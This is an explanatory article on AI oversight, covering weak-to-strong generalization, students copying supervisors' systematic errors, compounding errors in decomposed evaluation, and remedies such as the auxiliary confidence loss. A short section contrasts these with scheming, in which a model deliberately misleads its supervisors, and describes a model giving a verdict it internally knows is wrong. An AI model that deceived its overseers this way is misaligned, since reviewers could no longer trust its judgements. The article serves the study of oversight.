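# Copied supervisor errors and compounding errors in AI oversight

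## What are the two failures, and how do they arise?

AI developers shape a model's behaviour largely through feedback. People, or models standing in for them, judge the model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they judged good. The person or model that judges is the *supervisor*, and the model that learns from the judgements is the *student*. Assistants such as ChatGPT owe much of their behaviour to one version of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters' preferences determine which answers earn reward.

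Oversight depends on the supervisor being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Once the student becomes more capable than the supervisor, two failures become possible. The student may learn the supervisor's consistent mistakes along with the rest of the feedback (copied supervisor errors). Or the supervisor may break a hard judgement into many easy ones, and small mistakes in these may add up in the final judgement (compounding errors).

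### How supervision becomes weak

The simplest cause is length. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reader could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked for or is safe to run. The problem can also arise without such length. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will execute.

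*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists further causes. The material may be very technical (machine code) or very complex (a corporate computer network, a folded protein), or its effects may arrive late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Delay matters because it rules out waiting to see what happens. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A developer could in principle train a model on how such systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

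A supervisor in this position can still provide labels, but the labels are worse, and collecting more of them does not obviously help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) covers tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that a reviewer's approval no longer indicates that the work is correct. The paper describes two remaining options. Developers can train the model on something the supervisor can provide and rely on the model to generalize correctly from it, or they can improve the judgement itself, for instance by splitting it into parts that people can judge. Researchers had already been working on both for years when the paper was published.

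### Training a strong model on weak labels

The bolder option is to accept that the labels are poor and hope that the student becomes more accurate than they are. This could work because a large language model has already learned a great deal before anyone starts to supervise it. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether that code follows the user's instructions. On this view, the supervisor doesn't have to teach the student anything new; the labels only have to show the student which task to do, and even a bad set might manage that. When a student trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

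Nobody can yet run the experiment that matters most, with people supervising a model far beyond them on tasks they cannot judge, and then check the result against the truth. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, therefore moved everything down a level and put a small model in the human's place. Their set-up has three models:

1. **The weak supervisor.** The experimenters train a small model on correct labels for some task, then have it label a fresh set of examples. Its labels contain whatever mistakes a model of that size makes.
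2. **The student.** They train a much larger model on the small model's labels and on nothing else.
3. **The ceiling.** They train the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy stands for what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

From the three accuracies they compute the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the student's gain over the supervisor as a fraction of the gain that correct labels would have brought:

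PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test items, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 80%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.75. A student stuck at 60% would score 0 and a student at 80% would score 1. (A student that did worse than its supervisor would score below zero.)

Researchers still use this set-up. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, and again measured success by PGR.

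PGR has two limits. It requires correct labels for the ceiling model and for the test, and these exist for benchmark questions but not for the million lines of code. It is also an average. In the example above, the supervisor gets 40 items in a hundred wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. PGR would be 0.75 whether the student copied all 25 mistakes from the supervisor or all 25 were new. A student can therefore have a good PGR even if it has copied one particular mistake in full.

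There is good reason to worry about copying, because training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's label whether or not the label is right. In practice, students often outperform their supervisors anyway, although nothing in the objective rewards them for doing so.

### Splitting the judgement

The more cautious option keeps the human in charge and tries to make the human's judgement better. Leike and colleagues proposed one procedure for this, *recursive reward modelling*. It builds on ordinary reward modelling, in which a user gives feedback on an agent's outputs, a separate model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and the agent then trains to score well with the reward model. The recursion goes like this:

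1. The user trains a first agent, A1, by ordinary reward modelling, on a task simple enough for the user to judge alone.
2. The user trains a second agent, A2, on a harder task. A1 now helps with the judging. It might summarize long material, dig up relevant facts, or solve a smaller problem that the user has carved off.
3. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user to evaluate the outputs of agent A(k), for as many rounds as the task requires.

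Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To give it a single reward, the user would have to read the whole book and judge its quality, which takes a lot of time and effort. So assistants trained earlier extract the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarize how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train an agent to do it by judging the results directly. The user then scores the book with the help of the assistants' notes.

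The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production, so that each helper's task is simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to judge. It also depends on the helpers together covering every part of the evaluation. If no helper checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, for example, the novelist agent can do anything with the ending. The user's share of the work shrinks with each round, and by the time A(k) is in training, most of what the user knows about its output comes from other agents.

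Christiano and colleagues proposed *iterated amplification* in the same year. It breaks down questions, whereas recursive reward modelling breaks down evaluations. A human takes a question too hard to answer directly and thinks of subquestions that would help. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the human combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to predict the combined answer without the intermediate steps. Training a model to directly produce what a slower combined system produces is called *distillation*. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

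At the start the model answers at random, so the human answers a few easy questions unaided, and the model learns to answer those. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones that the model can answer. The model learns the harder questions too, and the process repeats with still harder ones. For the transit designs, the human might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost can be split again into construction, maintenance and disruption. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that if the model learned to imitate perfectly, it would give the answers of an enormous tree of humans, all consulting one another.

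Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation. In amplification as Christiano and colleagues tested it, the model learns to reproduce an answer that the human and the helpers have already put together. In recursive reward modelling, the agent has no such answer to copy, so it produces its own output and learns from how the human and the helpers judge it.

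### One research report, judged in two ways

Suppose an organization wants an AI system that can judge whether the conclusions of two-hundred-page research reports are sound. The organization's human reviewer is competent but cannot check everything, and has a bad habit of passing any report with a long reference list.

The habit is invented but plausible. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers written by AI systems with web search. Voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For a sample of roughly 800 conversations, the researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. In their statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations had nearly the same weight (0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and choosing a preferred answer is a looser judgment than certifying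 research. Still, we would expect this result if many people count references without opening them.

The organization now trains a strong student directly on several thousand of the reviewer's verdicts. The student could learn either of two rules: "pass the report if it is sound" or "pass the report if it is sound or has a long reference list". The rules agree on most reports. They differ on unsound reports with long reference lists, where only the second rule matches the reviewer's verdicts. Each of these examples makes the student more likely to learn the reviewer's habit.

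The reviewer's mistakes would have done much less harm if they had been random rather than systematic. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of the error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error varies unpredictably, and people generally assume that it averages to zero. In supervision, a *systematic error* is a mistake that follows a pattern in the input, so that a model can learn to predict it, while a *random error* is one that nothing in the input predicts.

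A second reviewer might have no bad habits but, through tiredness, give the wrong verdict on one report in ten at random. Nine labels in ten are then correct for every kind of report, so the best guess at the label is also the right answer. Given enough examples, a student that always makes the best guess could become more accurate than the tired reviewer. This does not work with the reviewer who trusts reference lists, because that reviewer labels all the unsound reports with long lists "sound", and ten thousand more labels would only reinforce the error.

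The organization could correct for the habit if it knew about it, but usually it does not. Burns and colleagues make this point about their own set-up, noting that most research on removing bias from training data starts from a known bias, whereas a weak supervisor's biases are unknown.

Suppose instead that the organization splits "Are the conclusions sound?" into one question per section, and splits each of those into questions about particular tables, calculations and claims. The result is a *decomposition tree*. The original question is its root, the questions that nobody splits further are its leaves, and every question is a node. Helpers answer the leaves, and their answers are used to answer the questions above them. The reference list now has little influence, because somebody is checking the tables.

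One helper reads a sample of 140 people as 1,400. Another misses that a table leaves out the participants who dropped out of the study. A third reports that an earlier experiment "confirmed" an effect when it had confirmed only half of it. These slips are small and mostly unrelated. The human at the root sees only the section verdicts, not the tables. Some of those verdicts rest on a slip two levels down, and the final verdict rests on them. If the organization then uses the final verdict for training, the next model learns from it and helps with the next round.

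Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of compounding errors in their experiments, which used toy problems and a hand-written program in place of the human. On a puzzle about applying a permutation many times, accuracy fell slightly with each added level, because each correct answer at a higher level depended on several correct answers below it. Leike and colleagues left open whether such losses would stay small in a realistic system.

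Compounding combines many local errors over several levels, and it differs from copying mainly in that the helpers' slips can be entirely random. Copying moves one bias from supervisor to student in one training step, so it needs a pattern that the student can learn. Random slips may well cancel out over a thousand reports, but that does not make the single verdict on this report more reliable.

### Why both failures are "benign"

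Neither failure requires a model with aims of its own. Researchers sometimes call such failures *benign* because of their cause, but the consequences can be severe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors could lead developers to release a dangerous AI system in the belief that it is safe, even though no AI system involved in checking it had tried to deceive them.

Both failures differ from deliberate deception, or *scheming*, in which a model misleads its supervisors to achieve a goal. A scheming judge would pass an unsound report because doing so served its goal. The student in the example passes the report because training rewarded that answer, and the helper misread the sample size by mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' own biases can also produce systematic errors when they oversee models more capable than themselves.

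These failures are not perfectly distinct from deception. A strong student model may internally represent that a report is unsound and still give the verdict the reviewer would have given. From the outside, this looks much like lying. Training on approval can also produce something that looks like concealment, without any model having to hide anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that training against human reviewers removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.

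## When does a student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Training rewards a student only for matching its supervisor's labels, so a student with unlimited data and enough flexibility to learn any rule would copy its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues make this argument about their own set-up, but the students in their experiments almost always beat their supervisors, so something must be keeping real students from becoming perfect copies.

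The argument depends on the supervisor always giving the same item the same label, as a trained model does. The labels are then a fixed function of the input, which a flexible enough student can reproduce. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, the student has no such function to reproduce, and unlimited data makes it less likely to copy them.

### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Two supervisors might each label 70% of items correctly on a task with two possible answers. The first makes mistakes at random, so every label has a 30% chance of being wrong. The second mislabels the longest 30% of items and labels the rest correctly.

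The first supervisor is like the tired reviewer in the previous section but makes more mistakes. A student that always gives the supervisor's more likely label is right every time. The student agrees with the supervisor on only 70% of items, but no other rule would agree more often. If the ceiling is 100%, PGR is 1.

With the second supervisor, the correct rule also matches 70% of the labels, but the rule "give the right answer unless the item is long, and then give the wrong one" matches all of them. The student learns that rule, gets 70% of test items right, and has a PGR of 0.

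Averaging away random errors also requires the supervisor to be right more often than wrong on *every kind* of item, not just overall. A supervisor that is right on 95% of the easy half and 45% of the hard half is 70% accurate overall, but the more common label on the hard half is the wrong one. A flexible student with unlimited data would learn to get every hard item wrong, which would leave it at 50% accuracy, well below its supervisor.

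In most experiments below, the supervisor is itself a trained model, so strictly speaking all its mistakes are systematic. Whether the student copies them depends on whether it can learn the pattern from the data and training it receives.

### The misfit inequality

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) answers this question for a simple kind of student, a pretrained model whose internal representation of the data stays frozen while training adjusts only a final layer. Such a student can compute only a limited set of functions, and training picks the one whose outputs are closest to the supervisor's labels.

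Write f for the true answers, w for the supervisor's and s for the student's, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between a and b. Then

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the *misfit*, d(s, w), which is how far the student is from its training labels when training ends. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 2.

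The proof treats every function as a point, and the functions available to the student as a region that contains the truth. The supervisor lies outside the region, and training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. If the region is convex (the average of any two functions in it is also in it), the line from student to supervisor and the line from student to truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

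The inequality therefore requires a convex region that contains the truth and a student that finds the exact nearest point, which in effect takes unlimited data. It also covers only numerical predictions scored by squared error. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues relaxes some of these conditions. If the truth is only close to the region and the student is trained on a finite sample, the inequality still holds up to extra error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the sample grows.

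Oddly, the student gains most from labels that it fails to fit, and Charikar and colleagues ask how to find weak supervisors with a large misfit. This doesn't justify training the student badly, because the inequality applies only to students that fit the labels as closely as they can. A student that ignored its labels would have an enormous misfit and learn nothing. The infinite-data argument is a special case of the result. If the region is big enough to contain the supervisor's own function, the nearest point is that function, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

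Later work has loosened the assumptions, but each result has come with a new limitation. Most of the tasks Burns and colleagues studied involve choosing between categories, where training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) proved a version for cross-entropy, but for an unusual training recipe. The student averages the outputs of many final layers (100 was enough in their experiments), and training measures the discrepancy between student and supervisor using KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction. The direction matters because KL divergence is not symmetric.

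*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both the convexity assumption and the requirement that the student be able to represent the truth. Without them, the result includes an extra term that can cancel the student's gain. The term is zero when the student's prediction equals the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Under squared error, such a student loses the part of its supervisor's error that varies among those possible supervisors and keeps the part they share. The distinction between random and systematic error therefore applies across supervisors too, and the student keeps a mistake that any small model would make but not one that arose by accident in a single small model's training.

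### Which errors the student inherits

A bound on the student's total error leaves open *which* mistakes it takes over. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a student that acts as a projection, meaning that the functions available to it form a flat space and training picks the nearest one. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student could represent and a part that it could not. Then

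supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + floor

Even with correct labels, a student may still make errors because it may be unable to represent the true function. This remaining error is its floor. When the student learns from a supervisor's labels, it copies all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest. It beats the supervisor only if the error it drops is larger than the floor.

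Li and Cai illustrate this with two cases in which the supervisor has an average squared error of 5, made up of a large component of 4 and a small one of 1. The student's floor is 2 in both cases. If the student cannot represent the large component, it inherits only the small one, and its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it cannot represent the small component, it inherits only the large one, and its error is 4 + 2 = 6, so the organization would have done better to use the supervisor.

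The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best one to learn from. If one supervisor has a total error of 10, of which the student can represent only 0.1, and another has a total error of 1.1, of which the student can represent 1, the second is about nine times as accurate, but its student inherits ten times as much error. Li and Cai prove that when a developer combines several supervisors and weights them by their own errors, the student's error above the floor can exceed the best achievable by an arbitrarily large factor.

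A supervisor's mistake is harmless if it depends on something the student cannot represent. But any language model can represent the length of a reference list, so by this account a student supervised by a reviewer who trusts long reference lists would fully inherit that habit.

In general, the organization cannot find out whether this has happened by studying the reviewer's labels more closely. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the unseen truth differs. Training on a particular supervisor's labels gives a student whose error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without some correct labels, no procedure for telling the two worlds apart is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

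These formulas are exact because the student is linear in its labels. Training on a blend of two supervisors' labels gives the same blend of the two students that each supervisor would have produced alone. Fine-tuning all the weights of a language model is not linear in this way. Such a model can also represent nearly any pattern in text that a supervisor might follow, so what the student can represent may not be much of a limit.

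### Limits on data and training

A student that can represent almost anything can also represent its supervisor's mistakes, so something else has to filter them out. The obvious candidates are the amount of data, the length of training, and regularization, which is any method that keeps the student to simpler rules or smaller weights.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, isolated the effect of data. In their first setting, supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, and both train until they fit their data perfectly, without early stopping or regularization. The supervisor learns from noisy labelled examples, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on m fresh inputs. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but only for certain values of m. With too few labels, it learns too little of the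 true rule. As m grows, it learns more of the supervisor's errors, and once m reaches the number of coefficients in the model, the labels fully determine the supervisor's rule and the student becomes identical to the supervisor.

The supervisor's errors in this example began as random noise in its own training labels. After training on that noise, the supervisor repeats the resulting mistakes consistently, so they are systematic for the student. More data from the supervisor can therefore make the student worse, although more data from the tired reviewer would help.

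When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the supervisor, the scarcity of either labels or features filtered out the supervisor's mistakes. Adding labels eventually destroyed the student's gain over the supervisor when labels were scarcer than features, but only helped when features were scarcer. They also cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples beyond some point wiped out the student's advantage over its teacher.

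Regularization is less predictable. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, earlier work by Moniri and Hassani showed that a well-regularized student can make up for a supervisor that had too little regularization. Li and Cai give an example in which the true value is 1 and the regularized student always outputs half of its label. The student answers 0.5 when the label is correct, but 1 when the supervisor overstates the value as 2, because the supervisor's error happens to cancel the student's own bias. This is luck and shouldn't be relied on. Burns and colleagues tried standard regularizers on large language models, including stronger weight decay and dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training), and found no significant improvement.

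Early stopping has a clearer mechanism. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied it with artificial data in which each example carries an easy signal, a hard signal or both, plus some noise. The supervisor is a linear network that cannot learn the hard signal, so it guesses on the 30% of examples that have only that signal. Its test accuracy was 85.1%, about as expected. The student is a nonlinear network that can learn both signals.

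The student outperforms its supervisor by learning from the mixed examples, which contain both the easy and the hard signal. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the easy signal, and the student learns from those labels to recognize the hard signal. It can then recognize the hard signal in examples that lack the easy one.

How well this works depends on the amount of data. With 75 examples, the student memorized all its labels and its test accuracy stayed near the supervisor's. With 2,000, it again memorized all its labels, including the wrong ones, but it learned enough of the hard signal to overtake the supervisor. With 20,000, the student reached almost perfect test accuracy early in training, while matching its training labels only about as often as the supervisor was right, as would be expected if it were rejecting the wrong labels. Oh and colleagues prove that with plenty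 of data there is a stopping point at which the student gives the true answer on every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

When they continued training, the advantage disappeared, and test accuracy fell to about the supervisor's level or lower. They observed this late decline but did not prove it, though their explanation is convincing. Each example affects the student in proportion to how badly the student fits it. Once the student is confidently right on the correctly labelled examples, they have almost no effect. The mislabelled examples still have a large effect, so they drive the rest of training, and the student begins to unlearn what it knew.

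A test on handwritten digits gave similar but noisier results. Oh and colleagues dimmed some of the digits to make them a hard signal and used a supervisor that was right about 86% of the time. The student was 1.4 points worse than the supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The student's accuracy varied by one to four points across the five runs at each size, so the rise and fall is only suggestive.

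### Copying in language models

The largest body of evidence on real language models still comes from Burns and colleagues. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been through pretraining only, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The models worked on three kinds of task:

- **Language datasets.** The researchers took 22 public benchmarks on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and turned each into a question with two possible answers.
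- **Chess puzzles.** The model had to produce the best first move from a given position.
- **Reward modelling.** The model had to predict which of several ChatGPT responses a human had preferred, using the data that trained ChatGPT's own reward models.

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels gave a PGR of more than 0.2 on the language datasets even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, PGR ranged from almost 0 to above 0.4. In reward modelling it was usually around 0.1. The reward-modelling result matters most because that task is the closest of the three to what human supervisors of AI systems do. Burns and colleagues say they cannot explain why the language and reward-modelling results differ.

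They did find that the students were copying. A model usually overfits by seeing the same examples repeatedly until it memorizes them. But when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct test labels rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch, when it had not yet seen any example twice. It must therefore have been learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes, as in the run of 20,000 examples above, rather than memorizing particular examples.

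To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues tested each student against correct labels throughout training and used the version that scored best. Compared with the end of training, this raised PGR by around 5 percentage points in reward modelling and by 15 points on the language datasets. The researchers call this "cheating" because a developer who had correct labels wouldn't need the weak supervisor. A developer could instead stop training when the student best fits the *weak* labels, but on the language datasets this left the student about 10 points short of the cheating version. All these gains may be slightly too high, because the best score in a noisy series is partly luck.

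The second sign of copying was agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. It was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 items. A student that was right on everything would agree with it on exactly those 70. If a student agrees on 85, at least 15 of the agreements are on items the supervisor got wrong, so the student shares at least half of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

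Sharing a mistake is a little weaker than copying it. Some items are hard for every model, and when there are only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong necessarily agree. A student trained on correct labels would share some of the supervisor's mistakes too. The fall in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying, because there the same student moves from right answers to wrong ones as it sees more of the supervisor's labels. (Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes also changes with the size of the student, in a surprising direction that a later section takes up.)

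A student that copies a mistake may still represent the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language datasets, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model that had already been fine-tuned on weak labels. A model fine-tuned on correct labels throughout reached 82%. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers contained copied errors.

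These results may all be too optimistic, because the pretraining data probably included questions much like those in the benchmarks, with human answers, so the students may have partly known the tasks already. Burns and colleagues therefore tested image models that had never seen a category label in pretraining. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. Two stronger models, each with a frozen representation and a new final layer, reached 60.7% and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, for PGRs of about 0.58 and 0.42. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor without having seen the answers before. The setup is also close to that of Charikar and colleagues, whose student has a frozen representation.

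### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

If the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes matters as much as the theory implies, changing that pattern while holding accuracy fixed should change the outcome. Burns and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first was a small, controlled version using SciQ, a set of science questions. They extracted a list of features from a mid-sized model and built supervisors that could see only the first k of them. The student saw the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly if it chose the right weights. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

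1. **The supervisor's own labels.** The student hardly improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. (Agreement stopped short of 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training used light regularization.)
2. **Correct labels with random flips.** The researchers flipped enough labels to bring accuracy down to the same level as the supervisor's. The student ended up substantially more accurate than its labels.
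3. **A supervisor's labels with random flips on top.** Here the supervisor used 300 features, and the researchers added varying amounts of noise to its labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the supervisor *before* the noise.

In the third result, the student learned from a single set of labels containing both kinds of error, and it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. A developer who saw only the student's improvement over its noisy labels might well conclude that it was correcting its supervisor, when it had only recovered the supervisor's original judgments.

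The second test used the language datasets. For each one, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. One set came from the weak model itself. For the others, they started with correct labels and flipped those for random items, the longest items, the shortest items, the items on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or the items on which that model was most confidently right.

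The students' results varied greatly between sets, even though the labels were equally accurate in each. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. Those trained on the weak model's own errors often improved for a while and then began to copy them. When the longest items were flipped, students began copying much sooner. This last set is a real example of the 70% supervisor described at the start of this section, and it is also similar to the reviewer with the reference lists. In both cases, the mistake depends on a surface feature that a model can learn from a handful of examples.

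Burns and colleagues warn against being reassured by the sets of errors that students copy less. A researcher can always choose errors that a student won't copy, most easily by using random noise, but people who supervise AI systems do not make that kind of error.

### Supervisors with a learned bias

Flipping the longest items biases a supervisor artificially. Bias more often comes from the supervisor's own training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors biased in this way. A *spurious correlation* is a link that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. For example, photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background, but this method fails on a photograph of a cow in a desert.

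They varied the share of such untypical images separately in the supervisor's training data and in the unlabelled images that the supervisor then labelled for the student. In their mathematical model, the student always beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can disappear even with unlimited labels.

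The experiments used five pretrained image models in various pairings on four benchmarks, which link birds to backgrounds, age to gender, objects to backgrounds, and cats and dogs to indoor or outdoor scenes. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding untypical images to the student's data increased the gain. When the supervisor had learned from the original skewed data, in which untypical images made up 5% or less, the gain was positive on all four benchmarks if the student's data were equally skewed. But the gain fell as Liu and colleagues made the student's data more balanced, and since the supervisor stayed the same, the student itself was getting worse.

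The usual advice is the opposite, to counter a spurious correlation by collecting more examples that break it. That probably backfires here because a biased supervisor gets those examples wrong. When cows in deserts are rare, the supervisor's mistakes about them are rare too, and the student has little chance to learn the pattern. In a balanced set they make up half the data, and the supervisor labels many of them as camels. The same could happen to the organization in the running example. If it suspected a problem with long reference lists and sent the reviewer a large batch of unsound reports that had them, it would collect several hundred more examples of the reviewer's mistake.

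These experiments trained only the final layer of each student, on image tasks that each had one known bias. A language model with all its layers trained could behave differently, but the mechanism does not seem to depend on anything specific to images.

### Students that can predict the supervisor

In most of these experiments the student had to work out the supervisor's mistakes from the labels alone. Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which the prompt revealed the weak supervisor's label. They added the text "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt in the language datasets, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" when that was the supervisor's label for the item. The student could then match its supervisor perfectly by repeating a word from the prompt.

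It did almost exactly that. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. Even the auxiliary confidence loss, a remedy examined in the next section, raised it to only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The student was the same capable model with the same knowledge of the tasks, and the only difference was that it could predict the supervisor's answers more easily.

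Real supervisors do not usually write their verdict into the question, so 0.002 is a worst case. But a student that could predict human judgement well enough would behave much as if the verdict were there. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people make judgements and repeat common errors, but pretraining gives them no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. Burns and colleagues consider this difference one of the main weaknesses of their set-up, because it probably makes copying look rarer than it would be with human supervisors. One check they propose is to have third-grade pupils supervise a strong model and see whether the results are similar.

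## What stops a student from copying mistakes?

A student that copies a mistake may still represent the right answer internally, as Burns and colleagues found with their probes. Most remedies try to use this internal answer as a second opinion on each item. They differ mainly in how they decide when it should override the supervisor's label.

That decision determines which mistakes a remedy can catch. A supervisor is unsure about some of its wrong labels, and a method can discount those by checking how confident the supervisor was. But the reviewer who passes every report with a long reference list has no doubts about those reports. To catch that mistake, a method needs some reason to distrust a label the supervisor gave with full confidence.

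### The auxiliary confidence loss

In plain fine-tuning, the target for each item is the supervisor's label, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The *auxiliary confidence loss*, which Burns and colleagues proposed, replaces this with a mixture:

target = (1 − a) × weak label + a × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the question is whether a report is sound. The supervisor's label is 0.3 (probably not), and the student currently gives 0.8, which rounds to 1. With a = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's output slightly. With a = 0.5, the target is 0.65, so training lowers the output, which still favours "sound" but less strongly. In plain fine-tuning, a is 0 and the target is 0.3, so the student's answer would change to "not sound".

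Once a reaches 0.5, no label can push the target for this item below 0.5, because even a weak label of 0 leaves the target at a. From then on, the supervisor can change the student's answer only indirectly, through what the student learns from other items.

The student's own predictions shouldn't get that much weight from the start, because the student first has to learn the task from the labels. Burns and colleagues therefore raise a steadily from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. For the item above, the target passes one half when a reaches about 0.29, roughly 8% of the way through training for the largest students.

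Burns and colleagues reset the rounding cut-off for every batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half the items round to 1. They chose half because their datasets contain equal numbers of each answer. With a fixed cut-off, a student could satisfy the added term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. The drawback of resetting it is that an item's target depends on the other items in its batch. In a batch of 32, if sixteen other items score above 0.8, the student's 0.8 rounds to 0 and the target drops to 0.075. This balancing made little difference for most pairings and datasets, but it improved results significantly in a few settings.

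For datasets with unequal classes, they suggest estimating each class's share from the supervisor's predictions, which could let a systematic error back in. If a reviewer passed too many reports, the estimated share of passes would be too high, and the student would have to label some unsound reports as passes to match it.

### What happens when the student is wrong

The formula does not include the correct answer. If the report is unsound, the supervisor's 0.3 was the better answer, but the target is still 0.825, so training reinforces the student's mistake.

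The same thing happens to mistakes that the student has already copied. If supervisor and student both give 0.9 to an unsound report with a long reference list, the target is 0.975. The loss protects the student only on items where it disagrees with the supervisor and is right, so the student has to reach the right answer before it learns the supervisor's error. Early in training, a is small and the student learns mostly from the supervisor, so it could copy an error that depends on an obvious surface feature before its own answers count for much in the target.

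Burns and colleagues report that on the language datasets, the loss nevertheless raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, a student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on. Students also did less copying late in training. For large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping training at the best point, as judged by the correct labels, raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning.

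When the gap between student and supervisor was small, the loss had little effect or made results slightly worse. This is unsurprising, since a student barely better than its supervisor gains little from relying on its own predictions over the supervisor's.

When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, training with the confidence loss gave an average PGR of 0.046 with an uncertainty of 0.108, so the true improvement could easily be zero. A student that can read the supervisor's answer in the prompt has little need to work out its own, which leaves the confidence loss with no independent answer to preserve.

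Burns and colleagues' best remedy for reward modelling, where PGR had been only about 0.1, was to first fine-tune the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, ignoring which response people had preferred. They intended this to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model before it saw any weak labels. It raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student a little help.

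### Why the loss suits classification

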